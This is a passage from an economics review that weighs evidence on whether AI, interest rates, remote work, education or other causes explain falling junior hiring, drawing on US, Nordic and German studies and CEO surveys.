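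Interest rates therefore look like a good explanation for what happened in 2022 and 2023, but not for what came later. Rates stopped rising in mid-2023 and have since come down, yet the shortfall of young workers in the US payroll data kept growing through June 2026. SIEPR similarly finds a direct effect of AI more plausible from 2024, when models had improved and more firms used them.

### Remote work

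Remote work could make juniors a worse investment without changing what they can do. A senior in the same office can answer a junior's question in passing, but a senior at home has to arrange a call. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) model this by assuming that each junior takes up more of a senior's time and needs longer to become a senior. In the worked example, a junior hire earns the firm about $9,100 over five years. An extra $5,000 of seniors' time in each of the first two years cuts that gain to about $500. If the junior instead learns more slowly and produces $10,000 less in each of years two to four, the firm loses about $7,300.

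Field studies support both changes. Lambert and Schindler cite the study of engineers who got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and another in which one office day a month made remote workers more productive.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, gives the largest estimate of remote work's effect, attributing 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to it. The researchers compared remote-friendly occupations, such as software development, with in-person ones, such as nursing. According to Fortune (2026), unemployment among young graduates in the remote-friendly jobs rose by about a percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24. Most of that period came before AI could do much junior work, so the estimate is better evidence about how the decline in entry-level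 hiring started than about its causes in 2026.

Lambert and Schindler compared remote work and AI as possible causes. They assembled 243 million records of new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They calculated the share of hires that went to juniors, meaning the bottom two of seven seniority levels, and the share of adverts that asked for three years' experience or less. They scored each occupation for AI exposure with the index the Stanford study uses, and for remote work by the share of its adverts in 2021–22 that offered at least one day a week away from the office.

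Remote-work and AI-exposure scores rank occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Either score alone predicts the decline in junior hiring. Financial analysts score about two standard deviations higher than carpenters on remote work. By 2025 the junior share of hires had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations like financial analysis than in those like carpentry, a difference of roughly one hire in 20 going to someone more senior instead of a junior. An equally large difference in AI exposure predicts a fall of about the same size. The share of adverts asking for little experience fell by about 3 points on either measure.

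When Lambert and Schindler entered both scores in the same calculation, the AI effect mostly disappeared. The figures below are changes in the junior share of hires between the years before the pandemic and 2023–25, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each score.

| Comparison | Remote work | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states, each score alone | −1.69 | −1.34 |
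| Occupations within states, both together | −1.42 | −0.41 |
| Groups of occupations within firms, each score alone | −1.88 | −1.59 |
| Groups of occupations within firms, both together | −1.57 | −0.45 |

About 84% of the remote work effect remains, compared with about 30% of the AI effect, which is then often too small to distinguish from zero. In the job adverts, the AI effect changes sign.

A calculation like this can separate two overlapping causes only through the occupations where they differ. Family therapists and lawyers can often work remotely but are relatively little exposed to AI. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks have to work on site but do work that AI can do. Junior jobs should have disappeared among tellers and receptionists if AI was the main cause, and among therapists and lawyers if remote work was. The result therefore depends heavily on a minority of jobs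 that are unlike software development or accounting.

The remote-work score also has an advantage in this comparison because it records what employers offered in their adverts, whereas the AI score records GPT-4's ratings of what a language model could do. Lambert and Schindler checked whether this mattered by simulating a world in which AI caused the entire decline and the AI score contained a great deal of random error. Even when the error was as large as the real variation, they found a misattribution rate of only 4.8%. But the simulation covers only random error. If the AI score is systematically wrong, for instance because it rates jobs on what AI might do and not on where firms adopted it, the comparison could still be unfair.

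Lambert and Schindler also tested actual remote work. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22 later shifted their hiring and job adverts away from juniors by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than other firms with similar exposure to both remote work and AI. There was no equally broad measure of firms' AI use for a matching test. They acknowledge that their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and do not rule out large effects of AI.

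The timing also doesn't fit remote work neatly. Offices emptied in 2020, but the junior share of hires started falling about two years later. Lambert and Schindler suggest that remote work affected hiring with a delay, as emergency arrangements became more permanent over 2022 and 2023. They date the start of the decline to late 2022, while the economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, reads the same chart as showing a decline that began early that year, before ChatGPT was released.

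Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford got a different answer from payroll data. They found that young workers in jobs more exposed to AI lost ground both in occupations that people can do remotely and in those they cannot. Adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's remote-work score reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 17.9 points to 15.2. When the Stanford researchers followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of hires. The remaining differences lie in the data. LinkedIn profiles cover some people better than others, and Lambert and Schindler define juniors by the level of the job, while the Stanford study uses age. A 30-year-old who retrains as a programmer would therefore count as a junior in Lambert and Schindler's data but not in the Stanford study.

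The remote-work and AI explanations may be linked. Deming argues that remote work divided junior jobs into separate routine tasks in machine-readable form, which made them easier to hand to AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) tracked mentions of AI tools in job adverts and found that firms that went remote were also more likely to adopt generative AI afterward. If so, the remote-work score partly identifies firms that later used AI, and a calculation that includes both scores would attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. Separating the two effects would require data on which firms actually adopted AI.

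### Education

Adjusting for education weakens the Stanford result far more than adjusting for interest rates or remote work does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, from November 2022 to June 2026. They then repeated the comparison for each other possible cause, using occupations with similar values of that factor.

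| What they adjusted for | Gap at ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.179 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 |
| Remote work offered in adverts | −0.152 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −0.091 |
| All three | −0.080 (not significant) |

A gap of −0.179 means 17.9 percentage points slower growth. About half of the gap disappears when the comparison is between occupations with similar shares of graduates. In the larger panel of firms that starts in 2021, more than two-thirds of the gap disappears.

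Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs in general. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were 16 to 19 when schools and campuses closed in spring 2020, and employers may find them less well prepared than earlier recruits. That would reduce hiring most in jobs that require a degree, which also rank high for AI exposure. If so, the adjustment removes an effect that AI did not cause, and the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI.

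But AI may reduce entry-level hiring mainly by replacing the codified knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. If so, losses would be heaviest in occupations with many graduates, and the share of graduates would predict the losses about as well as the exposure index does. Adjusting for that share would then remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure, so the larger, unadjusted figure would be the better estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the ends of a range.

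The true range is wider, because hardly any occupations allow a direct comparison. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the calculation relies on an estimate of how a graduate job without AI exposure would have fared. The margin of error around −0.091 runs from about −0.20 to +0.01, which includes both the whole original gap and no gap.

Jobs that few graduates do are more informative, since changes in the quality of degrees should matter little there. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed, and this gap extended to workers as old as 30. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall and differed less by exposure. Education can't explain the pattern in the first group, so that pattern supports AI as a cause. The decline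 across graduate jobs could reflect either AI or a broader problem with graduate hiring.

### The hiring boom, taxes, offshoring and the supply of graduates

Firms that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 would hire fewer afterward. The invented software firm keeps 300 juniors by hiring 100 a year to replace the third who leave or are promoted. Suppose it hires 160 in each of the two boom years and ends up with 400. It could get back to 300 by hiring 33 people in 2023 and then return to hiring 100 a year. Overhiring alone would therefore cause a deep but short drop in hiring. The drop would last longer if fewer juniors left or were promoted. If only a fifth did so each year from 2023, the firm would hire nobody that year, 44 people in 2024 and 60 a year after that, even though it still wanted 300 juniors.

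Together, the boom and the fall in turnover can explain years of low hiring and a one-time fall in the number of juniors. They do not easily explain why the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs was still widening in 2026. The gap also extends beyond the technology sector. The Stanford estimate for young workers hardly changed when the researchers left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms. High-tech industries employ only about a tenth of college-educated workers, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

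A change in US tax law made developers more expensive at about the same time. Until 2022 a company could deduct the cost of developing software, which is mostly developers' pay, from its taxable profit in the year it spent the money. From 2022 it had to spread the deduction over five years, or 15 for work done abroad. A startup that took in $10 million and spent $10 million on developers made no profit, but it could deduct only $1 million in the first year, so it owed tax on the other $9 million. The burden eased as deductions from earlier years built up, and in 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

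The rule could have contributed to the fall in tech hiring in 2022 and 2023, especially at startups short of cash. But it raised the cost of senior developers as well as juniors, and it does not apply to bank tellers or customer service staff. It also can't explain why the junior share of hires fell in Britain, Canada and Australia. If it had been a main cause in the United States, junior hiring should have started to recover after the 2025 change, but the shortfall of young workers grew over the following year.

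Offshoring would affect many of the same tasks as AI, because work that a manager can specify in writing and check on a screen is easy to send to a country with lower wages. In US payroll records, a job sent abroad would look the same as a job never filled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that young workers also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that cannot be done remotely, which are hard to move abroad. They conclude that outsourcing is not the only cause. The test is indirect, and offshoring could still matter in software, where the work is easiest to move.

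A growing number of graduates would make each job harder to get and could raise graduate unemployment. But it would not reduce the number of young people firms hire, and it would normally lower starting pay in exposed jobs, a drop the payroll data do not show. Tucker mentions rising education among workers in exposed occupations as another possible reason for earlier shifts in young workers' employment. For example, more people could be staying on for a master's degree and starting their careers at 24 instead of 22, which would reduce the number of 22-to-24-year-olds in work even if they all find jobs later.

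*How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, a St. Louis Fed paper by William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, relates young people's employment to several possible causes at once: weaker demand for labor in general, rising demand for AI jobs, shrinking manufacturing employment, a smaller foreign-born population and changes in women's federal employment. About a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds was associated with growing demand for the skills that AI jobs require, Higher Ed Dive reported. Rodgers and Kassens interpret this as AI raising the requirements for a first job. An employer that wants AI skills may still need a person, but prefer one who already has them. The one-third is an association, and the labor market changed in many other ways as demand for AI skills grew, so some of it may be due to causes the model leaves out.

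## Hiring at firms that adopt AI

Studies that rank occupations by their exposure to AI can't show whether firms that use it hire differently. Two accounting firms may recruit similar graduates, borrow at the same interest rate and have the same remote-work policy, but only one may use AI, and these studies give the graduates at both firms the same score. If AI is behind the fall in junior hiring, the firm that uses it should cut its intake first or by more, whereas both firms should cut if something else has hurt graduate jobs in general. To compare firms this way, researchers must identify which ones use AI and when they started, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

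### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger use job adverts to identify firms that have adopted AI. Their data come from Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce records from LinkedIn profiles and adverts. The data cover 281,111 US firms, with 161 million jobs going back to 2015 and 199 million adverts since September 2021. Revelio assigns each job one of seven seniority levels, based on the job itself and the person's work history and age. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the bottom two levels as junior.

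In the study, a firm counts as an AI adopter if it has advertised at least once for a "GenAI integrator," someone whose job is to build generative AI into a firm's work. A search for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" found about 603,000 adverts. A language model then filtered out those that only mentioned AI in passing, such as one for a customer service job at a company that sells AI recruiting software. This left about 132,000 adverts from 10,433 firms. These firms make up 3.7% of the sample but account for 16% of employment.

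Firms that adopt AI average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms. About half of the adopters are in information or professional services, and juniors make up 41% of their staff, compared with 55% at other firms. Because of these differences, the useful comparison is between changes in junior staffing at the two groups rather than levels.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at future adopters as at other firms. At adopters it began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. For the invented software firm with 300 juniors, that would be 27 jobs. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters for years and continued to do so.

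Junior employment could fall at firms that adopt AI because those firms had a bad year. To account for this, Hosseini and Lichtinger also used a triple difference, which compares juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter. It allows for separate junior and senior trends in each broad industry, so a general slump in technology firms' junior hiring would not affect the estimate. The estimated fall in junior employment was again about 9%. Among adopters' juniors, the loss was concentrated in the 25% of occupations most exposed to AI, where employment fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed 25%. Senior employment in the most exposed occupations kept rising.

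Hosseini and Lichtinger also had a language model list the tasks in 355,000 adverts from 1,000 of the firms. Tasks that AI could speed up disappeared from junior adverts faster at adopters than at other firms, though this result is only borderline statistically significant. Senior adverts showed no such difference. The researchers also looked for signs that juniors with AI were taking over work that seniors used to do, which would raise demand for juniors, and found none.

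*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) measures how much of the work described in US job adverts AI could do. The share rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, a shift in advertising away from jobs more exposed to AI accounts for 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within the same kind of job account for 39%. The shift in advertising dominated for senior jobs, while junior jobs changed in both ways. The paper doesn't identify which firms use AI, so it can't show whether adopters led the change.

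### The missing hires, by industry and university

Firms that adopted AI ended up with fewer juniors because they hired fewer. After the start of 2023, they hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison with other firms would predict, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Promotions out of junior jobs hardly changed.

Hosseini and Lichtinger say junior hiring fell by about 80% at firms that adopted AI, which seems far too large. They divide the drop of 4.0 junior hires a quarter by an average of 5.06, which looks like the average for all firms, most of them small. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so 4.0 fewer is a drop of about 27%. This smaller figure also fits the employment result better. The average adopter had around 225 juniors, and a net loss of 2.9 a quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or about 8% of them.

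Junior hiring fell at adopters in all seven industry groups that Hosseini and Lichtinger examined, including manufacturing, retail, education and health care, while senior hiring held steady or rose slightly. This is good evidence that the end of the technology boom doesn't fully explain the decline. Some of the groups are small, though; health care, for example, has only about 240 adopters.

A language model rated each junior's university from 1 for the most selective, such as Harvard and Oxford, to 5 for the least selective. Juniors from middle-tier universities had the largest losses at adopters, and those from the top and bottom tiers had the smallest. Exposure to AI does not explain this pattern, because the exposure of juniors' jobs rises steadily with the prestige of their university.

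One possible reason is the return a firm gets from hiring a junior. If graduates of elite universities learn faster, they may still be worth hiring after AI has taken over some of their first-year work. Graduates of the least selective universities cost less, with predicted pay of about $52,000 against $86,000 at the top, and do work that is less exposed to AI. Graduates of universities in the middle have neither group's advantages. This is a guess, since nobody has measured how quickly new hires from different universities become productive.

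### Declines that came before the adverts

The timing of the fall in junior employment casts doubt on the claim that AI was already doing juniors' work. In their main comparison, Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter throughout if it posted an integrator advert at any time up to March 2025. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first such advert, for a total of about 500 by the end of 2022. By the paper's own test, roughly 95% of the adopters had therefore not yet adopted AI when the group's junior employment began to fall.

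A second calculation addresses this by aligning firms by the date of their first advert. Junior employment at adopters matched that at other firms for the eight quarters before the advert, started falling about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is the order we would expect if AI caused the cuts.

The two calculations are hard to reconcile. By September 2024, about three-quarters of the adopters had posted their first advert. Even if those firms had all lost the full 8%, the whole group would have been down only about 6%, and most had advertised too recently to have lost that much. So at least a third of the 9% seems to have come from firms that had not yet advertised, or from something that affected future adopters as a group. Some firms probably used AI before they advertised for people to integrate it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that managers cut hiring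 because of what they expected AI to do, but they can't test this with their data.

Between 2015 and 2021, firms that later adopted AI did not shrink more than others after an unexpected rise in interest rates, and their total employment grew slightly faster. Borrowing costs are therefore a less likely explanation for their cuts to junior hiring, although no rate increase in those years was as steep as those of 2022 and 2023.

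The main sample leaves out the roughly 800 firms that hired the most people, because they would dominate the averages. These probably include most of the big technology companies that SignalFire tracks. When Hosseini and Lichtinger added these firms back and assumed they had all adopted AI, the decline in junior employment was about the same size.

### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using the same Revelio workforce data and the same definition of a junior. They had better evidence of AI use because they could see what each of 21,559 businesses paid AI vendors through Ramp, a company that processes card and bill payments. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

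Kharazian and colleagues then ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those first three months. The top third spent about $34 per employee a month, and the rest less than $3. They compared each group with firms that had not yet started spending on AI but would later spend at a similar rate. The figures below are average differences over the two years after adoption.

| | Heavy spenders | Light spenders |
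|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average employees before adoption | 27 | 193 |
| Change in total employment | +10.2% | −0.6% (not significant) |
| Change in entry-level employment | +12.0% | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Change in entry-level share of staff | +1.1 points | −0.5 points |

The heavy spenders are very small firms that had about ten entry-level employees each before adoption, so a 12% increase is roughly one extra junior per firm. They employ about 5% of the people who work at the adopters in the table, and the other 95% work at firms where junior employment did not measurably change. The gains at heavy spenders are statistically clear only in the information industry, which includes software and internet companies.

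It's also doubtful that AI caused those gains. A third of the adopters had venture capital backing, compared with about a tenth of the firms that never adopted. A startup that has just raised money can buy AI tools and hire staff in the same month, and would appear in the data as a heavy spender that grew after adoption. Comparing it with later adopters accounts for permanent differences between the two kinds of firm, but not for a funding round that pays for both the tools and the hiring. Heavy spenders' total employment also differed noticeably from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption.

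The result for light spenders is more relevant to the firms Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, which are also larger. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 5% of entry-level jobs to a gain of about 2%. Hosseini and Lichtinger's 8% is the loss at the end of two years. Since employment starts to fall only after two quarters, the average loss over those years would be about 3%, which is within that range. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other about larger firms. They differ about small ones, where AI may help a growing company grow faster.

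Company size may have a separate effect on hiring. In a survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), those at larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, while those at smaller companies were more likely to expect more technical jobs.

The data vendor Coresignal used a test much like Hosseini and Lichtinger's in *Companies Building AI Are Hiring More Junior Office Workers, Not Fewer*, and also found more junior work at firms that use AI. Entry-level office jobs made up 13.3% of adverts at firms recruiting people to build AI, against 7.8% at similar-sized firms in the same industry. But the study compares levels, not changes, so a firm whose share had fallen from 20% to 13.3% would still have a higher share than its peers.

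### Denmark, Sweden and Finland

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys about AI chatbots to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet neither earnings nor hours changed measurably for individual workers or workplaces. An earlier version (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations and ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

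That result is consistent with a considerable fall in junior hiring. If workers in their early twenties worked a tenth of a workplace's hours and their number fell by 9%, total hours would fall by 0.9%, well within the 2% that the study could not rule out. Earnings data for people who already have jobs also don't cover people who were not hired.

Another Danish finding is stronger evidence against AI as the cause. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard found the same divergence between younger and older workers in Denmark that the Stanford payroll study found in the United States, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. If chatbots were replacing juniors, firms that encouraged chatbot use should have lost more juniors than other firms.

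AI could still be responsible for cuts in entry-level hiring. Employees use chatbots whether or not their employer encourages it, so firms that encourage use and firms that don't may differ less than their survey answers indicate. The kind of use may also matter. An employer that encourages staff to use a chatbot mostly gets use that complements their work, whereas a firm that hires an integrator may intend to automate whole tasks. The Danish result and Hosseini and Lichtinger's could then both be right, because they concern different kinds of adoption.

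Lodefalk and colleagues avoided having to identify which Swedish firms had adopted AI by comparing jobs within the same employer. They found a 5.5% relative decline among young workers in the most exposed jobs. Nearly all of it came from reduced hiring, and the change in departures was about a quarter as large. Swedish law makes it hard to dismiss established staff, which would favor cutting recruitment instead, but US adopters also cut hiring rather than dismissing staff, without such a law.

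In Sweden, many of the missing recruits may be young women. Women hold about 54% of the highly exposed jobs among workers aged 22 to 25, largely because they are concentrated in payroll, administration and customer service. On a separate measure, young women's employment in exposed occupations fell by about 1.6%, against 0.7% for young men. Lodefalk and colleagues are cautious about the size of this difference because the men's figure is measured against less exposed jobs for young men, which were also shrinking.

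Lodefalk and colleagues can't tell whether the employers that cut the most were those using AI. They also report that Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen, using similar data and methods, found no comparable decline in Finland. Adjusting the Swedish sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations barely changed the Swedish result. Finnish employers may have adopted AI less intensively, or Finland's vocational training may steer young people into less exposed jobs. There is little evidence yet for either explanation, but both countries have the same AI tools, so AI's abilities alone are unlikely to explain why Finland didn't see a similar decline.

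### Who counts as an adopter

Researchers' tests for whether a firm has adopted AI give very different results, even within the United States. Kharazian and colleagues collected the survey figures in the table below, and the other figures come from the samples in the two American studies.

| Test of AI use | Firms that pass |
|---|---|
| Advertised for an AI integrator by March 2025 | 3.7% |
| Advertised for one, or has an employee whose LinkedIn profile describes such work | 13.6% |
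| Census Bureau survey: uses AI in any business function, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| Paid for AI three months in a row (Ramp customers) | 26% |
| Executives say the firm uses AI, November 2025 | 78% |

Part of the spread in adoption rates comes from differences in dates and kinds of firm, and the rest comes from some tests being easy to pass. Baslandze and colleagues found that adoption is widespread but shallow at most firms and consists mainly of subscriptions. An executive whose company has a few ChatGPT accounts can truthfully say the company uses AI, but it would fail the integrator test.

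If many supposed non-adopters actually use AI, the estimated effect will usually be too small. Suppose AI use cuts junior employment by 10%, and half of the firms in the comparison group use it without being counted as adopters. Junior employment in that group would be down 5% on average, so the measured gap would be only about 5%. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked for this by also counting firms as adopters if their employees described AI integration work on LinkedIn. That raised the number of adopters from 10,433 to 38,441, but the estimated decline stayed at about 9%.

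Other errors work in the opposite direction. A firm that posts 1,000 adverts is more likely to include one for an AI integrator than a firm that posts ten, so the test tends to select large firms that were recruiting heavily after September 2021. These firms might have cut back in 2023 even without AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that adopters' junior employment did not rise unusually fast before 2023, which it would have done if the later fall were the reversal of a boom. The test also counts firms that integrate AI for clients as adopters. An IT consultancy could lose junior work because its clients cut their budgets, and still count as an adopter because it advertised for an AI developer to work on client projects.

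An advert shows that a firm intends to use AI, but the project may fail or never start. Some evidence suggests that most of the projects were real. The share of LinkedIn job descriptions that mention AI terms rose by 3.5 percentage points at adopters between early 2021 and late 2024, compared with 0.7 points elsewhere. But only 42% of LinkedIn entries include a description, and people may add AI terms to their profiles to attract recruiters.

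Neither American study reports separate results for listed and private firms. Kharazian and colleagues give the shares of adopters backed by venture capital and private equity, but they don't compare hiring between the groups. The Danish and Swedish comparisons are based on employers' encouragement of AI and occupations' exposure to it, so they don't separate firms by ownership either.

Omitting shareholder pressure matters most for Hosseini and Lichtinger's result, because large firms are more likely to be publicly traded. A listed company that cancelled its graduate intake in 2023 under pressure to raise profits, and started an AI project the same year, would look like a firm whose AI had replaced its juniors. The triple difference would not remove this error, because pressure for quick profits also affects juniors more than seniors. If that pressure explains much of the 9% decline, the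 decline should be larger at listed adopters than at private adopters of the same size and industry.

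## Cutting junior hiring because of what AI is expected to do

At many of the firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger class as AI adopters, junior employment was falling before the firm had advertised for anyone to bring AI into its work. This would happen if managers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. A graduate hired in 2026 would start to pay off in about 2029, so a manager who expects AI to do a trained worker's job by then has a reason not to hire, even if AI still can't do the graduate's first-year tasks.

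A manager who is unsure how AI will affect the value of juniors may also prefer to wait. The worked example assumes even chances that AI makes juniors more or less valuable from year three. If the firm hires now and dismisses the junior if juniors become less valuable, it gains about $2,400 on average. If it leaves the job empty for two years and then hires only if juniors have become more valuable, it gains about $18,500 on average, because it avoids losing $40,000 in the first year on someone it will have to dismiss. This assumes that two years are enough to learn which way AI has changed juniors' value, that the firm can manage without the work, and that good recruits will still be available. The last assumption is doubtful if many firms wait and then all start recruiting in the same year.

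Freezing recruitment is a cheap way to wait and see what AI can do, because the firm pays no severance and can reopen its graduate program the next autumn. Layoffs are harder to undo because people who knew the firm's systems have left. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* cites a Careerminds survey in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for between 25% and 50% of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half.

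### What 415 chief executives plan

The Oliver Wyman Forum, the research arm of a management consultancy, and the New York Stock Exchange surveyed 415 chief executives between January and March 2026, 266 of them at public companies. *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% planned to shift away from junior roles over the next one to two years, up from 17% in 2025. A third planned to shift toward midlevel roles and 10% toward senior ones (VCPost, *More Companies Looking To Slash Junior Roles in Shift Driven by AI*, 2026). Only 17% planned to increase the share of junior roles (Swezey, *AI poised to tilt job market leverage toward older workers*, 2026).

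Two-thirds of these companies (67%) were still mainly planning or piloting AI, and 53% found it too early to judge the return, up from 41% a year earlier. Only 12% reported cost savings or revenue gains above 10% from AI. Half of that group, about 25 companies, planned to shift away from juniors. Roughly 180 companies in the whole survey planned to do so, which means about six in seven of them had yet to see gains that large. This fits the idea that firms are cutting junior hiring because of what they expect AI to do, although AI can take over a good deal of junior work before it saves a company 10%.

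The survey question asked how the chief executives expected their "workforce pyramid shape (seniority mix)" to evolve, and mentioned neither AI nor hiring. VCPost wrote that executives directly linked the change to AI, but a chief executive who wanted fewer juniors because sales were weak could have given the same answer. A company can also lower its share of juniors by adding experienced people while keeping every junior job. Probably only a minority planned to do this, because 74% of the chief executives expected to hold total headcount flat or cut it by more than 5%.

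Changes in the sample also somewhat exaggerate the jump from 17% to 43%. North Americans made up 140 of the 165 respondents (85%) in 2025, but only 56% in 2026. The 2026 regional figures imply that about 35% of North American chief executives were inclined to move away from juniors, compared with 50% in Europe and 69% in the Asia-Pacific region. With the 2025 mix of regions, the 2026 total would be about 38% instead of 43%, so most of the increase remains. In a matched comparison of North American companies, the share shifting toward midlevel roles rose by 19 points.

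Companies that earn good returns on AI were more divided about juniors. Half planned to shift away from them, but 24% planned to shift toward them, compared with 17% of companies still struggling to see returns. Kreacic and colleagues suggest that some advanced users find AI makes entry-level staff more valuable. Only about 50 companies are in the good-returns group, so the 7-point difference amounts to the answers of three or four chief executives.

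Replacing juniors with midlevel staff poses a practical problem, Helen Leis of Oliver Wyman told Bloomberg, because people need to learn the company and the job before they can manage AI agents. For now, companies can recruit experienced workers whom technology firms have laid off.

### Planning horizons and headcount cuts

The chief executives spent half of their planning time on horizons of less than a year, up from 43% in 2025, which on its own suggests short-termism. But those with the longest planning horizons were the most likely to plan headcount reductions. If impatience were the main reason for cutting staff, they should have been the least likely.

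Patience can make an anticipatory cut more attractive, because a patient firm gives more weight to a junior's later years, when it expects AI to reduce the junior's value. In the worked example, expecting AI to take over $15,000 of a junior's output in each of years three to five lowers the value of hiring by about $17,900 at a discount rate of 10%, but by only $12,600 at 25%. The forecast matters less to an impatient firm, but that firm may still decline to hire the junior because the return comes too late.

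The finding is still weak evidence against short-termism in junior hiring. It concerns plans for all staff, not actual junior hiring, and Kreacic and colleagues give no matching figure for juniors. Company size may also explain it, because large companies may do more long-range planning and have more people to cut. Chief executives of the largest companies spent 42% of their planning time on the coming year, compared with 54% at small companies, and 39% of companies with revenue above $10 billion planned cuts, compared with 28% of the rest.

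Technology, media and telecom companies fit the short-termist explanation better. Their chief executives spent only 16% of their planning time on horizons of five years or more, the lowest share of any industry, and 43% planned cuts, the highest share. Planning time is also an imperfect measure of patience, since a chief executive can devote a third of it to a five-year strategy and still cancel a graduate intake to meet the quarter's earnings target.

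### A choice between AI and another hire

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tested whether one feature of a junior job makes managers think AI could do it, which surveys of plans don't show. They ran the experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms, as part of a quarterly business survey by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. A little over half of the firms were in information and knowledge services and the rest in manufacturing, and the median firm had 38 employees. ZEW addresses the questionnaire to chief executives, and in an earlier round 73% of respondents were chief executives or board members.

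Every manager imagined that the firm had a long-term need for extra capacity on tasks that entry-level staff usually do. A random half considered standardized, clearly structured tasks, such as data maintenance, simple research and recurring customer questions. The others considered tasks that required professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. All then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

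The average rating for standardized tasks was 3.2, just above the midpoint. For complex tasks it was 0.54 points lower, after adjusting for differences between firms and managers. This gap is about two-fifths of the typical variation between managers' answers, and it did not differ significantly by firm size, sector or experience with AI. Managers whose firms already used more kinds of AI were more willing to choose it for either type of task. Two additional kinds of AI application were associated with a rating about 0.5 points higher.

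Managers were randomly assigned the tasks they considered, so the experiment is good evidence that the tasks matter and not just the junior label. It is weaker evidence about real hiring, because the managers faced no wages, budgets or applicants. The results also make it harder to justify cutting junior hiring in anticipation of AI. Trained workers mostly do complex tasks, which these managers were less willing to give to AI. If the managers are right, much of the trained worker's job will survive, and hiring a junior now can still be worthwhile.

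Before the experiment, the managers had said how they expected AI to affect their actual hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to hire more experienced people to supervise AI's work, but managers who expected to hire fewer outnumbered those who expected to hire more. About a quarter of firms therefore seem to think that AI will reduce the need for trained workers, which is the belief behind an anticipatory cut. The answers show only whether firms expect to hire more or fewer people, not how many, so a few firms planning large increases could outweigh many planning small decreases. Among information firms with at least 100 employees, 43% expected to hire fewer juniors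 because of AI.

Expectations also varied with revenue. Among the 129 firms that had lost revenue and expected to lose more, 41.9% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with mixed or steady revenue. The gap was larger for experienced staff, at 41.0% against 22.6%. Managers of struggling firms may be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway, or falling revenue may push them to automate. But falling revenue can't be the whole reason, because about 40% of firms with growing revenue also expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring. These growing firms were also more likely than others to expect an increase. Rost and Stephany did not plan this comparison in advance, and they treat it as exploratory.

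### How large the expected cuts are

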